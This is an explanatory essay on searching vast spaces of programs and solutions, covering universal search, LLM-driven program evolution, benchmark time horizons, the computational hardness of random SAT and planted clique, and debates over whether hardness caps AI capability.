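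Some public sites record failures. Left to Solve lists 57,410 open problems for AI agents to attempt and has a "Graveyard" page for every attempt that an agent has handed back, with the reason. TheoremDB keeps permanent records of attempts as well as proofs. Such records can show which methods fail and save other searchers from repeating them.

A failed attempt is weak evidence that a problem is out of reach, because nobody knows how long its shortest proof is. Aaronson was surprised that the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture was missing from OpenAI's October results, and assumed the company had tried it. PSI announced a proof of the conjecture a month later.

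## How are useful programs found among all possible programs?

Lean proofs are one kind of computer program, and searching for other kinds involves a similarly large number of candidates. A computer stores a program as a string of bits, and there are 2^n strings of length n. A program of 1,000 characters takes 8,000 bits, so it is one of about 10^2408 strings, most of which would not run.

### Running every program at once

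Universal search runs all programs side by side and stops at the first correct output. It uses no information about the problem except how to check an answer. A program of l bits gets 2^-l of the computing time, so each added bit halves its share. The shares add up to no more than one if no program in the programming language is the beginning of another.

The search works in rounds. In round k, it runs every program of length l up to k bits for 2^(k−l) steps. In round 10, for example, a 3-bit program runs for 128 steps and a 10-bit program for one. An l-bit program that needs T steps finishes in the first round where 2^k is at least 2^l · T. Each round takes at most 2^k steps, so all the rounds up to that point take less than about 4 · 2^l · T steps. *Searching for Bobby Fisher* also includes the time T_v needed to check an answer and, ignoring small factors, gives a total time of 2^l · (T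 + T_v).

The optimality claim comes from Levin's two-page 1973 paper *Universal Sequential Search Problems*. The claim applies to problems of the form "given x, find y such that A(x, y) is true", where the length of y and the time needed to check A are both polynomially related to the length of x. Every such problem has an algorithm whose running time is optimal up to a constant factor and an added term polynomially related to the length of x. The constant may depend on which rival program is fastest, but not on x.

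Computational Complexity's *Universal Search* (2003) applies this to factoring. Anyone can write down a factoring algorithm within a constant factor of the fastest possible one without knowing what the fastest one is.

The constant, about 2^l, makes the method impractical. Suppose the best program is 100 bits long, about as much as 12 characters of text, and solves the problem in a millisecond. Universal search would take about 2^100 milliseconds, or 4 × 10^19 years. If a millisecond is a million steps, a machine that ran as many steps per second as the Bitcoin network computes hashes would still need about 40 million years. Making the program one character longer would multiply both times by 256.

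Levin later recalled that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov was unimpressed by this kind of optimality, which he found too abstract. Marcus Hutter has since reduced the multiplying constant to just above one by running only programs proven to be correct and fast. But Jürgen Schmidhuber points out in *The New AI* that searching for those proofs adds a fixed amount of computation that may be just as unmanageable.

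*The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory* (Trevisan, 2010) considers whether the slowdown could grow polynomially with the program's length instead of exponentially. It can't unless P equals NP. For any answer y, a program barely longer than y can print it. A search with only polynomial slowdown would reach that program quickly, so it would quickly find every checkable answer, including cipher keys.

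### From length to probability

Universal search prioritizes programs by length alone. A prior assigns probabilities to programs before any are tested, and 2^-l for a program of length l is one choice. If a model writes a correct program with probability p, a searcher needs 1/p samples on average, so the search difficulty in bits is −log₂ p. For a 100-bit program that a model writes once in 1,000 attempts, the difficulty is about 10 bits instead of 100.

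Schmidhuber describes a version of universal search that adjusts its prior over programs after each solved problem. Each search is optimal for the current prior, but the adjustments may not be. A language model gets its prior from existing code and text. Because probabilities add up to one, making some programs more likely makes others less likely, so a prior helps only on problems whose solutions it favours, much as the no-free-lunch theorem implies.

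In 2021 OpenAI tested its Codex model on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises. With one sample per exercise, Codex solved 28.8%. With 100 samples, at least one was correct for 70.2%. If every exercise had the same success probability p of 28.8%, ten samples would have solved 97% of them and 100 would have solved practically all, so p must have varied greatly between exercises. At p = 1%, or 6.6 bits, at least one of 100 samples is correct 63% of the time, so most of the unsolved exercises probably had a p below about 1%. For some, p may have been so close to zero that no practical number of samples would help.

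DeepMind's AlphaCode took sampling much further in 2022. It wrote up to a million programs for each programming-contest problem, discarded those that failed the example tests, grouped the rest by behaviour and submitted ten. On one set of problems, it solved about 21% with 1,000 samples each and 34% with a million, so ten more bits of search added only 13 percentage points.

### Evolving programs

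Earlier program searches did not use language models. In 1987 Henry Massalin's superoptimizer tried every sequence of machine instructions, shortest first, until one matched a given function. This was practical only for sequences of up to about a dozen instructions. STOKE, a 2013 program from Stanford, instead changed instructions at random and scored each result partly by how many output bits were wrong. With that partial feedback, it found a version of a cryptographic multiplication routine that ran 1.6 times as fast as the one a standard compiler produced.

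Genetic programming, which John Koza popularised in the early 1990s, is a genetic algorithm that creates new programs by swapping parts between the better existing ones. In a well-known test where the program has to steer a simulated ant along a broken trail of food, Koza's method needed to try about 450,000 programs for a 99% chance of success. William Langdon and Riccardo Poli later showed that this was not much better than random search. Swapping random pieces of code often breaks both programs, so combining two good programs doesn't reliably produce another good one.

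Language models make more sensible changes. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. The system picks earlier programs from a database, has a language model modify them, then compiles and scores the results and adds the best to the database. It also keeps some programs that differ from the top scorers, for instance in length, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.

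The program can search for the answer instead of producing it directly. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) mostly used AlphaEvolve to evolve search methods, each of which had a fixed time to look for a good mathematical object. One call to the language model can therefore start a long search that needs no further calls.

The table shows how many programs each of several methods tried. FunSearch was AlphaEvolve's predecessor. A cap set is a collection of grid points with no three in a line.

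| Method | Programs tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic programming (1992) | About 450,000 | Steered a simulated ant along a trail |
| AlphaCode (2022) | Up to a million per problem | Solved 34% of a set of contest problems |
| FunSearch (2023) | Millions | Found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, up from 496 |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Thousands | Multiplied 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49 |
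| ShinkaEvolve (2025) | 150 | Improved the best known packing of 26 circles in a square |

The problems differ, so the falling numbers don't measure progress precisely. ShinkaEvolve also used stronger language models, whose training isn't included in the count. But small searches are now normal. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) examined 121 runs of four systems, which together proposed 10,672 different programs. A typical run of 100 rounds produced about 100 programs and made 134 calls to a language model.

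Some of these searches also produce new mathematics. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve to look for grids of zeros and ones that contain as many ones as possible without a forbidden pattern.

Counting programs is becoming less informative, however. Most of these systems generate each candidate with a single request to a model that can't run code. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), an agent develops each candidate by running its own experiments between official evaluations, so one counted program may represent many tests.

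### Long software tasks

Software developers increasingly use agents, which write code, run it, read the errors and revise it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures them by a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The estimate for Opus 4.6 ranged from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had too few tasks that were hard enough.

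The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that different treatments of the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. According to Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

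METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models do worse on tasks where success depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

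A model succeeds about half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, so it needs two attempts on average, which is one bit of search. But a second attempt helps only if something shows that the first one failed. An automatic test can do that for a sorting program, while somebody has to judge every attempt at a new evaluation or research plan.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks exaggerate what models can do at work because they favour tasks a computer can mark. Naam compares an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours, estimated from other benchmark scores, with figures from inside OpenAI and Google that are 133 and 177 times lower, which implies horizons of about 12 and nine minutes. As Naam discusses, the two kinds of figure aren't fully comparable, since employees may give a model impossible tasks. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason not to read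 benchmark horizons as the length of job a model can take over.

### Puzzles solved by writing a program

ARC-AGI-2 tests whether a system can infer a rule from very few examples. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then apply the same rule to a new grid. One way to find the rule is to search for a short program that reproduces all the examples.

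Case and Danger used an evolutionary search, with no neural network, to find such programs (*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*). It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in 30 seconds of processor time each. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning system in that year's contest scored 91.25% on hidden puzzles, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

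ARC-AGI-3 replaces the examples with small games that come without stated rules or goals. A system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. The best models scored 0.51% when the test appeared in March 2026. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2% in the standard setup, and GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% in a setup that preserved its reasoning between moves.

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check it against everything observed so far and use it to plan. Claude models scored about 99% on the public games this way. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra came to do something similar by itself, writing the rules in its own shorthand. A wrong prediction uses up one move but shows which rule needs changing, so the model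 can rule out many possible games at once.

### What tests reveal and what they miss

A wrong program usually gives more information than a wrong key. An error message often identifies the faulty line, and a program that passes nine tests out of ten is probably worth repairing. Programs also consist of parts that can be tested separately, which shortens the search much as lemmas shorten the search for a proof. Programmers have already written and tested many such parts, and a model can reuse them.

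Tests cover only some inputs, so a wrong program can pass all of them. AlphaCode's developers examined programs that had passed every test for a problem in existing collections. About 30% of these programs were wrong in HumanEval, and 60% were wrong in APPS, a larger collection. The developers reduced the share to 4% in their own collection by generating many more tests.

Larger searches make weak tests more dangerous, just as larger docking screens turn up more molecules with falsely high scores. Suppose one sample in 100,000 is correct, while one in 1,000 is wrong but passes the tests. A million samples then contain about ten correct programs and 1,000 wrong ones that pass, so a passing program has only about a 1% chance of being correct. Better tests would raise that chance, but more samples would not.

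Correct output may not be enough to make a program useful either. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that software project maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming tasks. They objected to the quality of the code and to breaches of the projects' conventions.

### Small programs that nobody can predict

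Some programs' behavior is hard to predict even from their full code. The busy beaver problem concerns Turing machines, which are minimal computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. A two-symbol machine with n states follows a table of 2n instructions. S(n) is the largest number of steps that any such machine takes before stopping when it starts on a blank tape. No algorithm can compute S(n) for every n. If one could, a program could decide whether any machine ever stops by running it for S(n) steps, and Turing proved that no program can decide this for all machines.

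*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved that S(5) is 47,176,870. There are only 16.7 trillion five-state machines, or about 44 bits. The team filled in each instruction only when a machine first reached it, which avoided listing machines that differ only in instructions they never use. This and similar shortcuts left 181,385,789 machines, a reduction of 16.5 bits.

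Evaluating the machines was the hard part. A machine that is still running might stop later, so the team had to prove that it never would. They wrote programs that did this for large families of machines, but 13 machines needed individual proofs. One of them starts repeating itself only after more than 5 × 10^51 steps.

There are about 6 × 10^16 six-state Turing machines. Bitcoin miners together compute that many hashes in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, yet S(6), the largest number of steps any of these machines takes before stopping when started on a blank tape, is unknown. One machine is known to stop, but only after more steps than an exponential tower of twos whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. For others, nobody knows whether they stop, and Blanchard and colleagues believe some of these questions are mathematically hard.

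Larger machines can encode famous problems. One with 25 states stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, meaning that some even number above two is not the sum of two primes. A 744-state machine stops only if the Riemann hypothesis is false, so the proof of the hypothesis in November 2026 implies that the machine never stops. A 748-state machine searches for a contradiction in the usual axioms of mathematics. If those axioms are consistent, the value of S(748) can't be proved from them.

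Most program searches avoid this difficulty because they need only one program that works in a reasonable time. Universal search interrupts each program when its share of time runs out, so it doesn't need to determine whether the program would have stopped. A time limit or a finite set of tests can't guarantee that a program is correct for every possible input. Someone who needs that guarantee can instead search for a program together with a proof that it is correct, and reject any program without one.

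## Which useful problems do behave like key search?

Outside cryptography, few useful problems resemble key search in every respect. Four tests help judge how closely a problem resembles it: a near miss scores no better than a random guess, similar candidates do not behave alike, experience with one instance does not help with the next, and only one or very few answers are acceptable. A problem that fails even one of these tests may be easier to search.

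### The four tests

A near miss, a candidate almost identical to the answer, is worthless on a login page, because the page rejects a password with one wrong character exactly as it rejects random typing. Number partitioning, an example used in *The Overlap Gap Property* (Gamarnik, 2021), is a borderline case. The aim is to split a list of numbers into two groups with sums as equal as possible. For 50 random numbers between 0 and 1, the best split leaves a difference of around 10^-14. Moving one number to the other group typically raises the difference to about one, compared with about three for a random split. The near miss scores better than average, but about a fifth of all splits score as well, so its score hardly stands out.

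Randomly drawn gift-card codes are a clear case where similar candidates do not behave alike, because a valid code gives no clue about the codes next to it. Drug molecules are a borderline case, since similar ones usually act alike but sometimes differ sharply. A score can also vary smoothly and still lead away from the answer, so it is necessary to check whether near misses score better than candidates further away.

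Experience doesn't help a thief guess the combination of a safe if the owner picks a new one at random after every opening. It helps somewhat with random logic puzzles. The solution to one puzzle has no bearing on the next, but a programmer can tune a solver on old puzzles and use it on new ones.

Finding a random cipher key is a clear case of a problem with a single answer. Bitcoin mining is a borderline case because it has an enormous number of acceptable answers, but they are too rare to guess easily.

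### Random satisfiability

Engineers translate tasks such as routing the wiring on a chip into satisfiability (SAT) problems. Each of n variables is true or false, and each clause rules out one combination of values for a few of them. In 3-SAT, every clause involves three variables. For example, the clause "a or b or not c" rules out only the case where a and b are false and c is true. A solution is an assignment of values that satisfies every clause.

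In random formulas, the difficulty depends mainly on the number of clauses per variable. A random assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so a formula with n variables and m clauses has 2^n · (7/8)^m solutions on average. This average drops below one at about 5.19 clauses per variable, but most formulas become unsolvable at a lower ratio, where a few formulas with very many solutions keep the average above one. Physicists predicted that this threshold is near 4.267. *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (Vorobyev, 2026) proves that large random formulas with 4.268 clauses per variable almost never have a solution, and the proof is formalised in Lean. A lower bound of 3.52 comes from analysing algorithms that find solutions up to that ratio.

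A formula with 200 variables has 1.6 × 10^60 possible assignments, about as many as the high estimate for drug-like molecules. At the threshold, an average of about 5 × 10^10 of these are solutions, so random guessing would be hopeless. Yet *Advancing Stochastic 3-SAT Solvers by Dissipating Oversatisfied Constraints* (2025) describes problems of this size as fairly easy for good solvers. Many of these solvers repeatedly pick a violated clause and change one of its variables, using the number of violated clauses as a guide.

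Larger formulas are harder, but even the worst ones are not as hard as most experts believed. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that any algorithm that solves every 3-SAT formula takes time that grows at least at some fixed exponential rate. OpenAI and Anthropic have refuted it, so for any such rate, however slow, some algorithm does better. That algorithm may still be far too slow to use.

With more variables in each clause, there is a wide range of densities (clauses per variable) at which formulas have solutions but nobody knows how to find them. For k variables per clause, solutions exist up to a density of about 2^k · ln 2. According to *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel* (Gamarnik, 2025), the best known algorithm, which Amin Coja-Oghlan published in 2010, works only up to a density of the order of 2^k · (ln k)/k. For k = 20, these expressions give about 727,000 and 157,000,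 although they are accurate only for large k.

Near the density where the algorithm stops working, the set of solutions changes shape. At lower densities, most solutions form one connected mass, and a searcher can move between them by changing a few variables at a time. *The Algorithmic Phase Transition of Random k-SAT for Low Degree Polynomials* (2021) describes how, at higher densities, the solutions split into exponentially many clusters, each with a tiny share of the total. Moving between clusters requires changing a sizeable fraction of the variables at once. *Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions* (2026) adds that some variables become frozen, which creates long-range constraints. A solver that sets variables one by one, using only nearby clauses, can then make an early mistake that it can't fix by changing only nearby variables.

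But clustering doesn't prove that a problem is hard. Gamarnik gives the example of the symmetric binary perceptron, another problem with random constraints. Its solutions are clustered at every density, but algorithms still find them up to a certain density.

### The overlap gap property

Gamarnik and others have identified a stronger condition, the overlap gap property, that does rule out whole families of algorithms. A problem has this property if any two good solutions are either very similar or very different.

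This defeats stable algorithms, whose output changes only slightly when the input changes slightly. Take a random formula and replace its clauses one at a time until all of them are new. Suppose that any two solutions, even to different formulas in this sequence, differ in either less than 10% or more than 30% of the variables, and that solutions to the first and last formulas always differ in more than 30%. If a stable algorithm solved every formula, its answer would change in small steps until it differed from the first answer in more than 30% of the variables. At some step the difference would have to be between 10% and 30%, where there are no solutions. The algorithm must therefore fail on at least one of these formulas.

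The sharpest results use patterns among many solutions instead of pairs. Guy Bresler and Brice Huang showed that, for large k, a family of stable algorithms based on low-degree polynomials cannot reliably solve random k-SAT above about 4.9 times the density that Coja-Oghlan's algorithm reaches. Their argument also covers algorithms that make each decision from a small neighbourhood of the input. *Strong Low Degree Hardness for Stable Local Optima in Spin Glasses* (2025) strengthens their result.

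An unstable algorithm can still succeed. *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property* (Li and Schramm, 2024) proves that finding the shortest path between two points in a random network has the property, although navigation software solves such problems quickly. A small change to the network can make a completely different route the shortest, so no stable algorithm can find the shortest route both before and after the change. *Overlap Analysis of the Shortest Path Problem* (2025) shows that the gap disappears when researchers formulate the same problem differently. Like the landscape measures, the overlap gap therefore depends partly on how researchers describe the candidates.

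### Planted clique

In the planted clique problem, any two of n people know each other with probability one half, except that k people chosen at random all know one another. The task is to find those k people.

With unlimited computing power, anyone could find the group once k exceeds about 2 log₂ n, because groups that large almost never arise by chance. For a million people the formula gives 40, although the largest chance group would have about 33 members. No real computer could check all of the roughly 10^192 ways to choose 40 people from a million. Every known polynomial-time algorithm needs k to be at least some fixed fraction of √n, and √n is 1,000 for a million people.

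The square root comes from random variation. Each person knows about 500,000 others, give or take 500. Belonging to a hidden group of 1,000 adds about 500 acquaintances, which is enough to detect, but belonging to a group of 100 adds only 50, which is lost in the variation. Near misses score well, since a set of 99 of the 100 hidden people plus one outsider would have almost every possible link. But only about one in a hundred random sets of 100 people contains even one hidden member, so a searcher almost never gets close enough to see a higher score.

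Guessing a few members correctly makes the rest easier to find. Each correct guess rules out about half of the remaining outsiders, because they don't know that member and everyone in the hidden group does. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) combines this trick with faster ways of counting small patterns of links. The table applies the paper's growth rates to a million people but ignores constant factors, so the figures are rough.

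| Size of hidden group | Steps with earlier methods | Steps with Kunisky and Mao's methods |
|---|---|---|
| 607 | 10^12 | 10^12 |
| 332 | 10^18 | 2 × 10^14 |
| 152 | 10^24 | 3 × 10^19 |
| 76 | 10^30 | 2 × 10^25 |

Each halving of the group multiplies the work by roughly n. The new methods reduce the work but don't remove the barrier at √n. A related problem has gone even longer without progress. In a random network with no hidden group, a simple method that Richard Karp presented in 1976 finds a group about half as large as the largest one. According to Gamarnik, nobody has found a polynomial-time method that does better.

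### Parity equations

Such failures do not prove that a problem is hard. Hill climbing fails on parity equations, which specify whether a few bits contain an odd or even number of ones. Wein (2025) notes in *Computational Complexity of Statistics* that several popular methods for predicting hardness also wrongly predict that random parity equations with three bits each are hard to solve. For 1,000 bits, the methods predict this for up to roughly 32,000 equations.

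Yet Gaussian elimination, the method schoolchildren use for simultaneous equations, solves the system in about a billion elementary steps. It adds one equation to others so that a variable cancels, then repeats until the values can be read off. It never compares candidate solutions, so the ruggedness of the landscape doesn't matter.

A few errors are usually enough to defeat it. If 1% of the equations are wrong, the sum of 100 of them is right only 57% of the time, and the sum of 500 is right about half the time, no better than a guess. Most experts think noisy random parity equations are hard to solve, and cryptographers have based encryption schemes on them.

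However, noise doesn't always make the problem hard. *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (Błasiok, Lou and colleagues, 2026) refuted a conjecture that noisy equations are hard whenever every small set of them involves many different bits. It constructs such systems from an error-correcting code, and a decoder for the code can distinguish their results from random data even when a third of the equations are wrong. The construction needs a number of equations that grows faster than any fixed power of the number of bits, and it doesn't apply to randomly chosen systems.

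### Can low-degree polynomials predict hardness?

Researchers often predict whether a problem is hard by testing whether low-degree polynomials can solve it. Each term of such a polynomial multiplies only a few pieces of data together. For example, counting the triangles in a network takes a polynomial of degree three, because a triangle consists of three links. Wein explains that polynomials of degree around log n can imitate many of the best algorithms for finding hidden patterns in random data.

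In 2018 Samuel Hopkins conjectured that if polynomials of slightly higher degree fail, every polynomial-time algorithm fails. It applied only to problems that treat all items alike and whose pattern remains detectable after a small share of the data is replaced at random. The second condition was meant to exclude Gaussian elimination.

The predictions have matched the best known algorithms for dozens of problems. For planted clique below √n, *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) reports that polynomials fail until their degree reaches about (log n)². This fits the running time of exhaustive search, which grows as n raised to a multiple of log n.

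But Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues refuted a version of the conjecture that also covers slower algorithms (*The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, 2025). Mao then refuted the polynomial-time version (*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, 2026), after working out the construction and proof in discussions with OpenAI's GPT models.

Mao generates networks from a hidden algebraic rule that makes any small set of links look perfectly random, so low-degree polynomials detect nothing. Mao's test picks a few people and records which of them each of about √n others knows. It multiplies these entries together in many combinations, then uses Gaussian elimination to check whether the resulting columns of numbers are independent. In a random network they almost always are, but the hidden rule makes some of them dependent. This remains true after a small fixed share of the links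 has changed, so Gaussian elimination works here despite the kind of noise that was expected to make it fail.

Mao's networks are artificial, but Jia and Vijayaraghavan (2026), in *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery*, found that the method also fails on a more natural problem. The task is to tell whether a small fraction of the points in a high-dimensional cloud lie on a line, or all at one spot. Low-degree polynomials can barely detect such a small group, but a program can simply look for several points in the same place. The problem doesn't meet all of Hopkins's conditions, but researchers often apply the method to problems that don't.

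The method has some proven value. *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic* (Hsieh, Kane and colleagues, 2026) shows that if low-degree polynomials fail to detect a pattern in strings of bits whose order doesn't matter, no test can detect it once noise is added. For networks, the paper rules out only narrower families of tests.

None of the counterexamples gives a faster algorithm for planted clique. Wein mentions an argument that planted clique never met the conjecture's noise condition. The evidence that it is hard comes instead from decades of failed attempts and from proofs that particular families of algorithms fail. For a newly studied problem without such a record, a low-degree prediction is weaker evidence than it seemed in 2024, because the data may contain algebraic structure that low-degree polynomials don't detect.

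### Facts that nobody can infer

In planted clique, the network usually contains enough information to identify the hidden group, and the difficulty is computational. But if the group has only 20 members among a million people, the information is missing, because chance produces many groups of that size. No amount of computing can then show which one somebody planted.

Many ordinary secrets behave like key search. A password of 12 random characters has about 5 × 10^23 possibilities, and someone who has no data that depend on it can only guess, though watching the owner type it would make the search unnecessary. The space of possibilities can also be small. A ring buried somewhere in a field 100 metres square could be in any of a million patches ten centimetres wide. Reasoning can narrow the search only if there is evidence, such as the path the owner took. A metal detector helps because it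 gives a signal from nearby patches, not just the right one.

### Chaos and slow tests

Forecasts of chaotic systems fail for a different reason. Small errors in measuring the present state grow exponentially. If they double every two days, halving the initial error extends a useful forecast by only two days, and extending it by 30 days would take measurements about 33,000 times as precise. Faster computers and better models help until measurement error becomes the main problem, but they can't recover details that nobody measured. Even if a forecaster could generate every possible future, they couldn't tell which one was right before it happened.

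In other problems, such as clinical trials, there are few candidates but each test is slow or expensive. An apple breeder may wait five years or more for a seedling to bear fruit. When tests are slow, the number that must run one after another can matter more than the total, so even a search with excellent feedback can take too long if each test depends on the result of the last. At five years per test, the bit-by-bit search for a 128-bit key would take up to 645 years, while random guesses fixed in advance would take only five, because they could all be tested at the same time.

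## Do large search spaces limit what an AI can do?

Several writers have argued that hard problems will prevent any AI from becoming far more capable than people. Naam did so in two guest posts for the novelist Charles Stross, which Gwern quotes at length in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Naam points out that computational chemistry is still difficult, even though a dollar buys trillions of times as much computing as it did in the 1950s. Even the fastest and least accurate methods need four times the work for a system twice as large. Naam thinks designing a more intelligent mind is probably a problem of the same kind, so AI systems could not quickly build ever more intelligent successors. Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, replied that the answer depends on a series of probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

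In *The Myth of The Innovation Menace*, Myhrvold (2018) made a related argument about jobs. Myhrvold, Microsoft's first chief technology officer, expected machines to become smarter than people one day. But he thought people would always be needed to extend the range of solvable problems, because some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers. GeekWire reports that in 2025 he said AI still couldn't create a new abstract concept and reason about it, though he thought it eventually would.

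In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Adams (2026) argues that nobody can prove theorems about "intelligence" because the word has no technical meaning. Hardness does have a technical meaning, which covers every possible method, however clever its inventor. Adams, who helped start the AI laboratory FAIR, suggests using hard problems to confine AI systems, much as cryptographers use them to keep out attackers. He also expects AI systems to run into natural hard problems everywhere, as people do.

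Gwern reconstructs the argument in steps, which come to this:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are NP-hard or similarly difficult.
2. An agent can solve such a task only when the problem is small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than the others.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.
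6. An AI that becomes the best agent will therefore have only small long-term consequences.
7. Since this is true of each AI, all AIs together will have only small consequences too.

The conclusion depends on every step, so a critic needs to refute only one. Doing so would show that this argument fails to rule out large consequences from AI, but it would not show that AI will have them.

### Typical cases and good-enough answers

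The first premise treats worst-case difficulty as typical. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, yet researchers have found the shortest tour of 85,900 cities, out of about 10^386,500 possible tours. By 2007 they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. Gwern cites a planning program that turned a task into a satisfiability problem with almost 20 million variables and solved it in 14.5 seconds without undoing any choices.

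An agent can also change a problem to make it easier. A warehouse robot that navigates poorly can follow barcodes on the floor, and a self-driving car can use laser sensors to make up for poor vision. Naam's examples have also become less persuasive, because chemists get useful answers from approximations, and AlphaFold predicts most protein structures even though simplified models of folding are NP-hard.

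Myhrvold argues that computational hardness will protect mathematicians' jobs from AI, but Gwern points out that chess and Go are hard in the same sense, and Myhrvold gives both as examples of what AI does well. The argument also works only if people can solve problems that computers can't. Aaronson, in *My responses to GASARCH’s P vs. NP poll*, calls it a common misunderstanding that P ≠ NP would keep computers from replacing mathematicians. If P ≠ NP, machines will have no general method for automating mathematical discovery, but people don't have one either.

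### How much further can a stronger agent get?

Complexity theory describes how work grows with a problem's size, but not how fast a particular agent can do that work. Gwern notes that careful programming and specialised chips can speed up a calculation by several orders of magnitude, and that a powerful agent can also get more machines.

How much extra computing helps depends on how fast the work grows with the problem's size. Suppose one agent can carry out a million times as many steps as another. If the work grows as the square of the problem's size, that agent can solve problems 1,000 times as large. If the work grows as the seventh power, as in standard coupled cluster calculations, the agent can solve problems about seven times as large. If the work doubles with each added element, the agent can handle only about 20 more elements.

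More computing power alone leaves the best agent only slightly ahead on exponential problems. A better method can help much more, because it changes how fast the required work grows. For the same number of nodes, a chess program with an effective branching factor of 1.5 searches almost nine times as deep as one that examines all 35 moves at each position.

In a passage that Gwern quotes, Aaronson writes that machines would need only better heuristics than our imperfect ones to take over the world, not the ability to solve every NP problem quickly. Aaronson makes a similar point about everyday problems, where the goal is often just to find a better solution than one's competitors do.

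### Can each AI design a better one?

Naam calculated that if the work of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Naam seems to have taken the square root of two, about 1.4, which is 70% of two. But by the same rule, the team could only have built an AI as intelligent as the team, not one twice as intelligent. Gwern adds that an AI could always match its own intelligence by copying itself.

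Naam's second post avoids this inconsistency. It defines intelligence as the ability to do AI research and starts with a team of intelligence 1 that can build an AI of intelligence 2. A reader's spreadsheet showed that growth levels off under almost any assumption that makes difficulty rise faster than intelligence.

The table uses a simple version of this model. Each generation works for the same length of time and does work equal to its intelligence times its computing. Generation 1 is the first AI, with intelligence 2. In the last column, computing doubles with each new generation.

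| Difficulty of designing intelligence x | Generation 5, fixed computing | Ceiling, fixed computing | Generation 5, doubling computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to x | 32 | None | 33,000 |
| Grows as x^1.1 | 18 | 2,048 | 5,700 |
| Grows as x² | 3.8 | 4 | 32 |
| Grows as e^x | 3.1 | 3.1 | 6.5 |

The ceiling depends heavily on the exponent, which nobody knows. Growth can also level off far above the human level. Every ceiling disappears if computing power keeps doubling, which supports Gwern's objection that Naam holds resources fixed.

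*the ai explosion might never happen* describes a similar threshold for software. If returns to software research are above the threshold, each doubling of efficiency comes faster than the last, even on fixed hardware, until returns eventually worsen. If they are below it, each doubling takes longer. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also considers an intermediate case, in which AI only multiplies the speed of progress. Even that could be dangerous if capabilities then advanced faster than safety research and society's ability to respond.

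In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that philosophers who predict an intelligence explosion have not adequately supported the growth they assume. This is a better objection than Naam's because it doesn't require an estimate of how hard it is to design a mind.

### Small leads and many copies

Even if an AI could solve only slightly larger problems than people, its rewards might be much greater. Gwern compares the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, whose rating peaked at 2882, with the 2016 engine Komodo, rated 3358. At those ratings, Komodo would score about 94% on average in single games. If every game ended in a win or a loss, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Similarly, a shipping company that plans routes 1% or 2% more efficiently can gain a major advantage, because profit margins are only a few per cent.

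This reasoning is strongest where rivals compete for the same prize. It applies less to weather forecasting, because a slightly longer forecast is worth about as much to a farmer whether or not other forecasters can match it.

Small advantages can also accumulate over a long plan. An agent that makes a fatal mistake on 1% of steps completes a 100-step plan 37% of the time, compared with 13% for an agent that makes one on 2% of steps.

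The last step of the argument also doesn't account for how easily software can be copied. A world-class Go player takes at least 15 years to train, and only a few of the millions of children who learn the game reach that level. Copying a Go program to another computer takes almost no effort. Gwern argues that billions of human-level AI systems could transform society even if none could solve harder problems than a person can.

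### Which limits remain?

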